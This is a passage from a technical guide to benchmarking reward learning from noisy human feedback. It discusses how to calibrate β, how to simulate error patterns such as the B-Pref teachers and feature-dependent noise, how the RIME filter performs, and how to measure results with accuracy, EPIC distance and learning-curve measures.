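| Stop | Readiness to stop the robot as its mistakes accumulate | 2 | 0.1 |

The model for stops has a second parameter, which controls how quickly the supervisor forgets earlier mistakes. The model for ratings also has cutpoints, the levels of quality at which a person moves from one grade to the next. None of these parameters has an obvious equivalent in the other models.

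The test can't show which feedback type tolerates noise best because it corrupts the comparisons more heavily than the ratings. With β = 0.01, a teacher comparing two clips picks the better one only 50.2% of the time, even when it earns a full unit more reward per step. The ordinary rating model already includes errors with a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the same units. If the corrupted teacher makes these errors too, the extra noise raises the total standard deviation to only about 2.7.

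### Calibrating the coefficient on people

Ghosal and colleagues argue that researchers should measure β for each feedback type instead of assuming a value. They give people a known reward, for example by telling them what each colour of grid cell is worth, and ask for feedback as if that reward described their own preferences. Only β is then unknown, and they estimate it by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the feedback most probable. They use four randomly chosen calibration rewards with five queries each.

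The reward has to be known because β and the reward appear in the choice formula only as a product. A learner that sees only comparisons can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

Suppose someone answers 20 comparisons, each with a true gap of 2, and gets 16 right. The Bradley-Terry model gives a right answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). Setting this equal to 16/20 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, β = ln(4)/2 ≈ 0.69. The 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.2, so 20 answers are enough to identify a very careless person but too few to match noise levels precisely. If all 20 answers are right, the estimate is infinite.

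With simulated teachers in grid worlds, learning with the estimated β worked about as well as learning with the true one. When the teacher made many mistakes, learning with the estimate worked much better than learning with the common default of β = 1.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from the feedback on the other four. Calibrating β this way improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. However, the researchers had deliberately made demonstrations difficult by giving people slippery controls. A measured β therefore reflects both the type of feedback and the interface people used to give it, so a better controller could change the result.

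Some human errors do not fit the model. Calibration helped when simulated teachers paid too little attention to the future, but not when they were too optimistic about outcomes. The best-fitting β also varied more across rewards for the optimistic teachers, so a value measured on one task might be wrong for the next.

Ghosal and colleagues admit that it may be difficult to get people to internalize a calibration reward. People may also answer more consistently when told exactly what everything is worth than when working out their own preferences, in which case calibration would underestimate their errors.

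### Why overestimating β does more harm

If a learner assumes that people are more reliable than they really are, it gives their mistakes too much weight. Suppose it initially finds two possible rewards equally likely. Clip A is better by 2 under the true reward, and clip B is better by 2 under the other. The person mistakenly picks B. The probability of the true reward then falls to 40% if the learner assumes β = 0.2, to 12% if it assumes β = 1, and to 0.005% if it assumes β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a wrong answer, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

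Underestimating β mostly makes learning slower. With β = 0.2, a single right answer raises the probability of the true reward only from 50% to 60%, but ten right answers raise it to 98%. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever finite β the learner assumes. They therefore recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

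There is an exception when the learner chooses which type of feedback to request. In one experiment, simulated people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and chose its queries badly, which noticeably worsened the result.

Using the same default β for every feedback type can distort a robustness comparison. If noise pushes the true β for demonstrations far below the default but leaves the true β for comparisons above it, demonstrations will suffer from both the noise and the learner's overconfidence in them. Fitting β separately for each type at each noise level removes most of this overconfidence. If the aim is to test learners that do not know the noise level, the mismatch between the assumed and true β should be equally large for every type.

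### Equal information and equal human time

Bits of information are the only unit that applies to every feedback type in the same way. An error-free comparison carries at most 1 bit, and a rating on a ten-point scale at most 3.3 bits. Random flips reduce the maximum for a comparison to 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10% and to 0.28 bits at 20%. Ghosal and colleagues measure how much an answer is expected to change the learner's beliefs about the reward. They find that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons at high β but less informative at low β, so giving both types the same coefficient β does not ensure that they provide equal information.

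Equalising information is difficult because the information in an answer depends on the question and on what the learner already believes. Ghosal and colleagues could calculate it because they considered only 1,000 possible rewards, but it is much harder to calculate for a neural network. Equalising information also removes part of the effect under study. If noise destroys more of the information in ratings than in comparisons, that is a reason to call ratings less robust, but adjusting the noise until both carry the same amount would hide that difference.

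Matching feedback types by human time is closer to what a buyer of feedback cares about. If a comparison takes four seconds, ten minutes yields 150 comparisons. If 20% of the answers are randomly flipped, those 150 are worth about 54 error-free comparisons. If a demonstration takes a minute, the same time yields ten demonstrations, including any mistakes the demonstrator makes.

Giving each feedback type equal time does not determine how noisy it is. People make more mistakes when they hurry, so researchers would have to measure errors at the pace at which people actually work. Ghosal and colleagues leave out time and mental effort, and name both as future work. Equal time also confuses noise tolerance with speed. Comparisons might do better because people can give more of them in the same time, which is a good reason to collect them but doesn't show that they tolerate noise better.

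### Error rates measured in people

Human error rates vary widely even within one feedback type, which makes it hard to set each type's noise to a typical human rate. In Ghosal and colleagues' grid-world experiments, people made almost no errors in comparisons. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers contradicted the reference reward.

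The students knew only that the robot was supposed to do backflips, and their answers were checked against a reward function that experts had written by hand. Some of the "errors" may therefore be disagreements about what a good backflip looks like. By the rule for randomly flipped labels, the students' 100 comparisons would be worth only about four error-free ones. Yet the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues learned from them to do several backflips in a row, which suggests that the errors were not random. They may have fallen mostly on close pairs, or the students may have consistently preferred something slightly different that still led to backflips.

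An error rate of 40% is therefore a poor setting for a simulated teacher that flips answers at random, because random flips at that rate would probably do much more damage than the students' errors did. The figure also covers only comparisons, so an experimenter can't use it to decide how much noise to add to ratings or demonstrations. To set those levels, the same people would have to give every type of feedback on the same task with a known reward. Even a small study of this kind would be more useful than an error rate taken from another task.

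### Reporting results on two scales

Since no scale is right for every purpose, results should appear on at least two. This matters because the choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. Take these invented normalised returns:

| Feedback type | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Comparisons | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With equal disturbance at s = 0.2, ratings lose 0.06 and comparisons lose 0.10, so ratings appear more robust. If a calibration study found that people's ratings are typically off by three points and that they get 13% of comparisons wrong, those errors would correspond to s = 0.3 for ratings and s = 0.125 for comparisons. Interpolating between the measured points gives a loss of 0.10 for ratings and 0.06 for comparisons, so comparisons would then appear more robust.

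Both results are correct. The first shows that the learning algorithm tolerates a given amount of misjudgement better in ratings than in comparisons. The second shows that the mistakes people actually make do less harm with comparisons, because people are better at comparing than at rating. Someone buying feedback needs the second result, while a researcher trying to improve the algorithm may care more about the first.

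Adding a second scale usually requires no further training if the experiment covers enough noise levels. The experimenter can calculate the error rate, the disturbance and the best-fitting β for each corrupted dataset, then plot the same scores against any of these measures. The two most useful scales are equal disturbance and errors measured in people. Without human data, the error rate can replace measured human errors for ratings and comparisons, but the loss of true return is a better substitute for demonstrations.

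## Choosing the pattern of errors to simulate

A noise level determines how many answers are wrong, or how far off they are, but not which ones. Two simulated teachers can therefore have the same error rate and do very different amounts of damage. Suppose two teachers compare randomly chosen pairs of clips whose returns are spread evenly over the range, and each gets 20% of the comparisons wrong. One teacher flips answers at random, so the clips it confuses differ by a third of the range on average. The other gets only the closest fifth of the pairs wrong, and these differ by about 5% of the range on average. If someone kept whichever clip the teacher picked, the random flips would lower the return by an average of 6.7% of the range per comparison, and the near-tie errors would lower it by 1.0%.

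### The B-Pref teachers

Most studies of noisy comparisons take their error patterns from the B-Pref benchmark, in which Lee and colleagues define a perfect teacher and five imperfect ones. Each imperfect teacher differs from the perfect one in a single setting.

| Teacher | Setting | What it does | Human behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry model | Noisy judgement |
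| Myopic | Discount of 0.9 | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next | Remembering the end of a clip best |
| Mistaken | Flip probability of 0.1 | Reverses 10% of its answers | Accidental errors |
| Skipping | Return threshold | Gives no answer if both clips fall below the threshold | Refusing to choose between two bad clips |
| Equal | Gap threshold | Calls a draw if the returns differ by less than the threshold | Seeing no difference |

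With a discount of 0.9, the myopic teacher places 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. It can therefore rank a robot that runs well and then trips below one that shuffles along throughout.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold for the skipping and equal teachers at 10% of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the policy's return is 600, it earns an average of 30 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3. As the robot improves, the threshold rises, so the skipping teacher applies a stricter standard.

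The skipping and equal teachers never give a wrong answer. On a four-legged walking task, they led to better policies than the perfect teacher. The stochastic and mistaken teachers often seriously harmed performance, but the results don't show which error pattern is worse, because the two error rates differ. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time, while the stochastic teacher's error rate depends on how far apart the returns being compared are.

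### Errors that contradict each other and errors that agree

Under the Bradley-Terry model, no reward function can produce random flips, which are equally likely for every pair. With β = 1, the model gives an error rate of 10% when two returns differ by 2.2. If clip A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2, then A beats C by 4.4, and the error rate for that pair should be 1.2%. A teacher who flips 10% of answers at random gets each of the three pairs wrong 10% of the time.

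The individual answers can also contradict each other. If the teacher compares all three pairs and flips each answer with probability e, the answers form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% at an error rate of 10%. No reward function fits all three answers in a circle.

A stochastic teacher sometimes produces circles too, but mostly among clips that are nearly equal. With β = 1, it errs about once in 22,000 answers when the returns differ by 10. Fitting one of the teacher's errors usually requires only a slight change to the learned reward.

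A myopic teacher with no randomness never gives circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), because it ranks every clip by a single score. The score is wrong, but all the answers agree with it, so the dataset contains no inconsistencies that would reveal the errors. Collecting more answers averages out random flips, but it makes the learner more confident in the myopic ranking.

### Adapting the teachers to single clips

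The B-Pref teachers answer comparisons, so testing another type of feedback requires adapting them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had to adapt them in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* because their simulated users label single clips as good or bad. Each user scores a clip from 0 to 1, as a weighted average of features such as posture and energy efficiency, and labels it good if the score is above 0.5.

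The equivalent of a close pair is then a clip near the pass mark. In the milder of two noise settings, the equal teacher gives a label of one half to any clip within 0.1 of the mark. The myopic teacher calculates the features with extra weight on the end of the clip, and the mistaken teacher still flips 10% of labels. But the skipping teacher now drops 10% of labels at random, whether the clips are good or bad.

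The stochastic teacher changes even more. It was meant to err on close calls, but it now labels every clip almost at random. It labels a clip with score S as good with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(S − 0.5))), and Kim and colleagues kept β = 1. Since the score is never more than 0.5 from the pass mark, even a perfect clip is labelled good only 62% of the time. In B-Pref, the same β applies to rewards summed over a whole clip, where differences can be much larger.

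Kim and colleagues apply one of the five error types, chosen at random, to each label. The milder setting alters 16% of labels, and the stochastic teacher probably accounts for about half of these. Their results hold for this mixture of errors but can't show which type caused the harm.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested the effect of the error pattern in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They held the error rate fixed at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and changed which comparisons the teacher got wrong.

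| Kind of error | Pairs that the teacher tends to get wrong |
|---|---|
| Distance | Clips with similar states and actions |
| Encoded distance | Clips that a neural network compresses into similar codes |
| Magnitude | Clips that differ in the size of the robot's joint torques |
| Margin | Clips to which the current reward model assigns nearly equal returns |
| Hybrid (three versions) | Pairs that rank high on a weighted mix of margin and one of the kinds above |
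| Adversarial | Pairs on which the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer |

As printed, the formula for magnitude errors gives a flip probability above one half when the first clip has the larger torques and below one half when the second does. If the clips appear in random order, this flips half of all labels. A replication with a 10% error rate therefore needs a further step, such as flipping only the tenth of pairs for which the formula gives the highest values.

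The main experiments used three simulated walking or running tasks, with five runs per condition. The learner was RIME, the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues that filters out suspicious labels. These are some of the average returns at an error rate of 40%:

| Kind of error | HalfCheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 309 | 120 | 102 |
| Distance | 270 | 360 | 89 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 271 | 107 |
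| Margin | 2 | 113 | 120 |
| Distance-hybrid | 0.04 | 170 | 91 |
| Adversarial | 26 | 217 | 79 |

On HalfCheetah, the robot learned something from randomly flipped labels but nothing from labels with distance-hybrid errors. On Walker, returns were three times as high with distance errors as with random flips, although standard deviations of 166 and 104 over five runs make the size of that gap very uncertain. On Quadruped, the error pattern made little difference, probably because of a floor effect. The spread was even wider on a button-pressing task with a robot arm, where average returns were 68 for margin errors, 1,238 for random flips and 2,907 for magnitude errors.

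Li and colleagues conclude that their patterns are often harder than random flips, especially at an error rate of 10%, where the return was lower in 83% of cases. That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because on each task they compare all eight patterns with the same average for random flips. If the five random-flip runs happen to score high, every pattern can look harder. On Quadruped at 10%, the random-flip average was 575, with a standard deviation of 270, and all eight patterns fell below it. At 20%, the average was 328, and only four patterns fell below it.

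They also tuned the weight in the magnitude-hybrid errors separately for each task and error rate and kept the "optimum" value, which seems to mean the most damaging one. A pattern tuned to be damaging will tend to look worse than random flips, which have no weight to tune.

### Two meanings of a close pair

Margin errors nearly prevented learning on HalfCheetah. This is consistent with the idea that errors on close pairs are mild, because the pairs here are close according to the reward model, not the true reward. Early in training, a model may assign the same return to a sprint and a stumble, and the answer to that comparison is then very informative. Lee and colleagues found that learning on the four-legged task went best when the algorithm queried the most uncertain pairs, and margin errors corrupt the answers to those pairs. The teacher also gets every such pair wrong, whereas guessing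 would be right half the time.

A person who can't see the reward model can't make errors like these on purpose. Such errors are useful as a stress test but not for comparing feedback types, because each type produces a different reward model and so receives different errors. To simulate near-tie errors in such a comparison, the experimenter should define closeness by the true return.

### How RIME fared

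Cheng and colleagues designed RIME for random flips. The algorithm uses each label's loss under its current reward model to decide whether to discard or reverse the label. The threshold for discarding a label follows from a bound on this loss. If every correct label has a loss of at most 0.1, the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 90%, so a wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35. Any threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 then separates correct labels from wrong ones. RIME sets a looser threshold early in training, when the robot's behaviour is still changing and correct labels can also have a high loss.

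The method has trouble when the model is undecided. Both answers then have a loss of about 0.69, and the filter cannot separate right from wrong. If errors have already misled the model, correct labels have the higher loss, and RIME discards or reverses them. This may explain why it collapsed on HalfCheetah when three algorithms without a filter did not:

| Algorithm | Random flips at 40% | Distance-hybrid errors at 40% |
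|---|---|---|
| RIME | 309 | 0.04 |
| PEBBLE | 234 | 280 |
| RUNE | 296 | 240 |
| SURF | 71 | 73 |

RUNE encourages the robot to explore where the reward model is uncertain, and SURF creates extra training labels from the model's own predictions. For these algorithms, distance-hybrid errors were not clearly worse than random flips, so how much damage an error pattern does depends on the learning algorithm. The explanation is also incomplete, because Li and colleagues built the adversarial errors to evade RIME's filter, yet on Walker these errors did less harm than random flips at all four error rates.

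In the study, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But each of four equally good algorithms would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure is bad for RIME. Comparing RIME with PEBBLE is fairer, because RIME is PEBBLE with a filter and a better starting point for the reward model. The study's tables include 28 comparisons between the two on each task under errors that depend on the behaviour. RIME had the higher average in 24 on Quadruped, 20 on Walker and 10 on HalfCheetah. Filtering designed for random flips can therefore help with other errors, but not reliably.

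Li and colleagues improved the learner's performance by using information about the pattern of errors. On Walker with distance errors, they removed or down-weighted the labels for the most similar clips, in proportion to the known error rate, and the learner consistently outperformed plain RIME. At error rates of 30% and 40%, even ignoring half the labels helped.

### A language model as the teacher

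Li and colleagues also used real errors, made by a vision-language model (a language model that can process images). The model compared pictures of a cart balancing a pole and got 45.8% of the pairs wrong. The policy trained on these comparisons still reached a return of −201, while the one trained with random flips at the same rate reached −2,237 (closer to zero is better).

Under the rule for random flips, an error rate of 45.8% requires about 140 times as much data as error-free labels, which makes that failure unsurprising. But a teacher can also reach 45.8% by guessing on 92% of the pairs and answering the other 8% correctly. If those 8% are the clear-cut pairs, the learner gets correct labels where they matter most. Li and colleagues found that most of the model's errors were indeed on similar images, such as poles leaning at nearly the same angle to opposite sides.

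With larger and more accurate versions of the model, the contrast reversed. At an error rate of 7.0%, the model's labels gave a return of −158 and random flips gave −22. At 0.8%, the returns were −46 and −23. Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one seed because they lacked computing power. When fewer than one label in a hundred is wrong, the pattern of errors can hardly matter, so the gap at 0.8% probably reflects chance, and the reversal at 7.0% might too.

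In a harder task, where a robot arm had to push a football into a goal, the models were wrong on 30% to 46% of pairs, and no policy solved the task with either kind of error.

### Three patterns for every feedback type

The pattern of errors can matter as much as the error rate, so a comparison of feedback types should simulate at least three patterns for each type. Random errors represent misclicks and lapses of attention. Near-tie errors represent the limits of what people can see or judge. Systematic errors represent people who consistently notice, remember or want something other than the true reward.

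| Feedback type | Random | Near-tie | Systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Flip a fixed share of answers | Guess when the true returns are close | Give extra weight to the end of each clip |
| Rating | Replace a fixed share with any number on the scale | Move clips near the boundary between two grades into the wrong one | Become stricter over time, or avoid the ends of the scale |
| Demonstration | Take random actions now and then | Choose freely among actions of nearly equal long-run value | Follow an expert trained on a slightly different reward |
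| Correction | Make a random change to some clips | Miss small flaws | Fix posture but never speed |
| Description | Swap the values of random situations | Swap the values of similar situations | Overvalue every upright posture |
| Stop | Press the switch at random moments | Misjudge borderline cases | Always stop too early |

Systematic errors in ratings need the most thought, because some do almost no harm. One example is central tendency, the habit of avoiding extreme grades. If a rater moves every rating on a ten-point scale 40% of the way towards 5.5, a 10 becomes 8.2 and a 1 becomes 2.8. The typical error is 1.1 points, but the clips stay in the same order and the learned reward is a compressed version of the true one. Random errors of the same size would put many pairs of clips in the wrong order. Central tendency does harm indirectly, because ten grades shrink to six if the rater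 can give only whole numbers, and any random error becomes larger relative to the differences that remain.

Drift is a gradual change in the rater's standards. If a rater becomes stricter by 0.01 points per clip, the last of 300 clips gets three points less than it would have at the start. When the clips come from a fixed dataset in random order, this acts like a random error with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. When they come from a policy that improves during training, the best clips arrive last and get the harshest ratings, so the drift can hide three points of real progress. Drift hardly affects comparisons, because the rater judges both clips at about the same time. A simulation that leaves out drift may miss one of the main advantages of comparisons over ratings.

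Demonstrations can be consistently biased because the demonstrator pursues a slightly different goal. An experimenter could train the HalfCheetah expert with double the penalty for effort, so that every demonstration is competent but a little slow. The shortsighted demonstrators simulated by Ghosal and colleagues are another example. Demonstrations can also be biased by what they leave out. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) learned a starting reward from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. On robot-arm tasks, this worked slightly less well than starting from a reward written by a person or a language model. They attribute this to incomplete demonstrations, which kept the robot close to the behaviour it had seen. An experimenter could simulate this by recording expert runs from only a few starting positions.

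Within each feedback type, the three patterns should be equally strong. Strength can be measured by the error rate for comparisons, the typical error in points for ratings, and the average loss of true return for demonstrations. Reporting the error rate separately for close and clear-cut pairs also helps, because the two teachers with 20% errors would look the same if only the overall rate were reported.

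The same breakdown can show which pattern real people produce, if they give feedback on a task with a known reward. If their error rate stays the same whatever the gap between the clips, that suggests random errors. If it falls as the gap grows, that suggests near-tie errors. If people repeatedly get the same kind of clear-cut pair wrong, for example by preferring the smoother but slower run, the error is systematic. The experimenter can then give most weight to the pattern people show. Without such data, a claim that one feedback type tolerates noise better should cover only the patterns under which it did better.

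## Measuring outcomes: learned rewards, learning curves and thresholds

Errors in feedback damage the reward model first and then the policy trained on it, and an experimenter can measure the damage in either. Testing the reward model is quick and avoids the randomness of policy training, but someone paying for feedback cares about how the robot behaves. The two measurements often give conflicting results, so a comparison of feedback types needs both, and the experimenter should decide in advance which is the main result.

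### Accuracy on clean labels

Held-out accuracy is the simplest test of a reward model. The experimenter keeps some pairs of clips out of training, uses the true reward to label the better clip in each pair, and counts how often the model predicts a higher return for that clip. The same test works for a model fitted to ratings or demonstrations, because it also predicts a return for every clip.

The test labels have to be clean. If the teacher randomly flips a share e of them, a model with a true accuracy of a will appear to have an accuracy of

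$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 30% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 66% against them, and a perfect model scores 70%. Accuracy on noisy labels therefore falls as the noise rises, even if the noise has not made the model worse.

### Why validation loss is not comparable

Many studies report validation loss, which is the training loss calculated on feedback held back from training. It helps researchers decide when to stop training, but they can't use it to compare feedback types. The loss for comparisons is a negative log-probability, while the loss for ratings is in squared rating points, so a loss of 0.6 on one can't be ranked against a loss of 4 on the other. Even types that share a loss can differ in what the feedback covers. In the experiments of Metz and colleagues, ratings cover clips of up to 50 steps, while descriptions cover single moments.

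Validation loss on noisy labels can't be used to compare noise levels either, because even a perfect model can't predict a random flip. On clear-cut pairs, the lowest average loss that any model can reach is

$$-e\ln e - (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

A perfect model's loss is 0 without errors, 0.33 at an error rate of 10%, 0.50 at 20% and 0.61 at 30%. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.69, so at 30% a perfect model's loss is only slightly lower. For ratings, random errors with a standard deviation of two points add 4 to a perfect model's loss.

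The loss also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped and two models both rank every pair of clips correctly. If the first always predicts a gap of 2 between the clips and the second always predicts a gap of 10, their average losses are 0.33 and 1.00.

Metz and colleagues write that noise "leads to a clear decrease in validation loss", which literally means that the reward models improved. They probably meant that the models got worse, since they report elsewhere that noise harmed reward learning. Reporting accuracy on clean labels would have made this clear.

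### Correlation with the true reward

Correlation measures how closely predicted rewards rise and fall with true ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on the units of the prediction, which is useful because predicted rewards are rarely in the same units as true ones. Lee and colleagues, for example, limit each predicted reward to between −1 and 1.

Metz and colleagues calculated this correlation on separate validation data and found that it barely predicted the return of the trained policy. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the trained policies performed poorly. On the Humanoid task, the correlations were lower than for the other simulated robots, yet some policies, particularly those trained on demonstrations, performed nearly as well as the experts.

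Suppose, for example, that 1,000 clips have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a model predicts all of them perfectly except for one clip worth 0, for which it predicts 12. The correlation is still 0.99, because it averages over all the clips and one error barely changes it. But training a policy to maximise the predicted reward favours the clip with the highest prediction, so the policy will repeat that one clip forever and get no true reward.

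Now suppose there are eleven ways of moving, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. A model predicts 1 for the best and 0 for all the others. Its correlation with the true reward is only 0.50, but the policy that maximises its predictions is the best one. A reward model learned from demonstrations may be like this, since it has learned to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour, not to grade everything in between.

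The Humanoid result may also be partly due to the task. The true reward includes 5 points for every step that the robot stays upright, and an episode ends when the robot falls. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 5,000 points, or about 86% of the 5,818 averaged by the experts that Metz and colleagues used. Almost any reward model with positive predictions would train the robot to stay upright, and so to reach about that score, even if the model had learned nothing about walking.

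Noise affects the correlation less for demonstrations, but correlation is so weakly linked to return that this difference can't support a claim that policies trained on demonstrations tolerate noise better.

### Regret

Regret measures how much true return one loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one:

$$\text{regret} = J(\pi^*_{R}) - J(\pi^*_{\hat{R}})$$

Here $\pi^*_R$ is the best policy under the true reward, $\pi^*_{\hat{R}}$ is the best policy under the learned reward, and J scores both on the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues use normalised regret as their main measure. In small grid worlds one can calculate the best policy exactly, so regret depends only on the reward model.

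Nobody can calculate the best policy for HalfCheetah, so the experimenter has to train one, with no guarantee that it is the best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways that judging a reward model by the trained policy can mislead. The training algorithm may fail to optimise a good reward model, which makes the model look bad. A bad reward model can also look good if its errors happen not to matter in the test environment. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the model has learned to rank them A, C, B. The robot goes to A, as the person wants, and the error shows only when something blocks the way to A and the robot heads for C instead of B.

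### Reward distances and EPIC

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the two reward functions without training a policy. Their distance measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), is zero when the rewards differ only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged.

One such difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The robot gains when it enters a state with a high Φ and loses that gain when it leaves. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the robot can't influence.

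EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward function R into a standard form:

$$C_R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, taken over a random action A and a random next state S′, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of m over random states S. The draws of S, A and S′ are independent. If shaping has raised the reward for entering s′, it has lowered the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, and adding γm(s′) cancels the two. Subtracting m(s) does the same for s, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

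$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. It rises steeply as the correlation first drops below 1, so a correlation of 0.99 already gives a distance of 0.07. EPIC is a pseudometric, which means that two reward functions can have a distance of zero without being identical (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

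EPIC therefore ignores shaping, multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant, though these can matter in practice. A training algorithm with fixed settings may handle large rewards worse than small ones, and Metz and colleagues trained some of their policies on unscaled predictions. The constant matters when an episode can end early, which the standard form of EPIC doesn't cover. If a robot loses a point at every step and falling ends the episode, its best policy is to fall quickly. The constant can't be learned from comparisons between clips of equal length, because it adds the same amount to both, whereas ratings from 1 to 10 push the predictions above zero. A model fitted to comparisons could therefore match the true reward perfectly by both correlation and EPIC, and a robot trained on it could still learn to fall over.

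Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each distance three times, using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of both. They also trained policies on each reward, with nine seeds, and scored them on the true reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return |
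|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Distance predicted return well for the three learned rewards, which seems to contradict Metz and colleagues. However, these rewards fall into two groups that are very far apart, and telling a correlation of 0.99 from one of 0.35 is easier than ranking feedback types that all produce reasonable models.

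Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The random policy rarely visits that spot and the expert almost never does, so the distance is misleadingly small unless the transitions come from the mixture. When comparing feedback types, the experimenter should use the same broad set of transitions for every type, including some from the trained policies, because those policies will have found any such spots.

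EPIC also comes with a guarantee about regret, but a loose one. Regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert\, D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1-\gamma}$$

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward and K, which is at least 1, grows when the coverage distribution misses places that the best policies visit. Take γ = 0.99 and a typical reward of 1 per step, so that a robot earning 1 on every step has a discounted return of 100. At a distance of 0.07, the bound is at least 112, which is more than the robot's entire return. There is no guarantee in the other direction, because in some environments errors in the reward don't matter. If the next state is random whatever the robot does, every policy earns the same.

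*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the further objection that drawing S and S′ independently produces transitions no robot could make, and a neural network gives inaccurate rewards for transitions unlike those in its training data. A reward model that takes only the current state and action as input, like those of Metz and colleagues, avoids the impossible transitions but is still evaluated on random actions in states where no policy would take them.

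### Measures of the learning curve

The experimenter measures the policy by pausing training at regular intervals, running the policy for a few episodes, and recording the average true return. J(t) is the normalised return at step t, and T is the last step.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final return | Average of J(t) over the last k evaluations |
| Best return | Maximum of J(t) over all evaluations |
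| Area under the learning curve | (1/T) × integral of J(t) from 0 to T |
| Return at a fixed amount of feedback | Final return of runs that received exactly n answers |
| Steps to threshold | Smallest t at which J reaches the bar and then stays above it |

Best return is biased upward, and the bias grows as evaluations vary more. Suppose a policy's true average return is 0.60 throughout and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 evaluations will then be about 0.73. If the policy is less stable and the standard deviation is 0.10, the best will be about 0.85. Noisy feedback may well make training less stable, so it can raise the best return while the typical return stays the same. Choosing the best point in training also requires the true reward, which nobody has outside a simulation.

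The area under the learning curve combines speed with final level, so which feedback type scores higher can depend on when training stops. Suppose type A climbs steadily to 0.6 over 200,000 steps and type B climbs steadily to 0.9 over a million steps, and each then stays level. Averaged over the first million steps, the area is 0.54 for A and 0.45 for B. Over two million, it is 0.57 for A and 0.68 for B.

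Measuring return at a fixed amount of feedback requires separate runs for each amount. One can't read the return for 500 answers from the middle of a run that will get 2,000, because the policy has had less training at that point. Lee and colleagues therefore vary the maximum number of queries. Metz and colleagues trained on random subsets of their full datasets and found that comparisons held up relatively well with few answers, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. They warn that the subsets may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because they had calculated the rating scale and the clusters from the full dataset, which a person who gave only a few hundred ratings would never have seen.

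B-Pref calculates normalised return by dividing the average return when training on the learned reward by the average return when training on the true reward. For robot-arm tasks, it uses the success rate instead. The ratio works when returns are positive and a random policy earns close to nothing. In the maze of Gleave and colleagues, all the returns are negative, so the worst policy would get the highest ratio. The ratio would be 5.3 for the reward learned from demonstrations and 1.07 for the one learned from comparisons. The version of normalised return that puts the random policy at 0 avoids this problem. Studies use the same name for both versions, so readers have to check which one a study reports.

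The score also depends on which policy is evaluated. Gleave and colleagues learned from demonstrations with a method that trains a policy alongside the reward. That policy scored −5.4, almost as well as one trained on the true reward, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. Because the choice of procedure can change the score this much, a comparison needs to use the same procedure for every feedback type.

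### Time to reach a threshold

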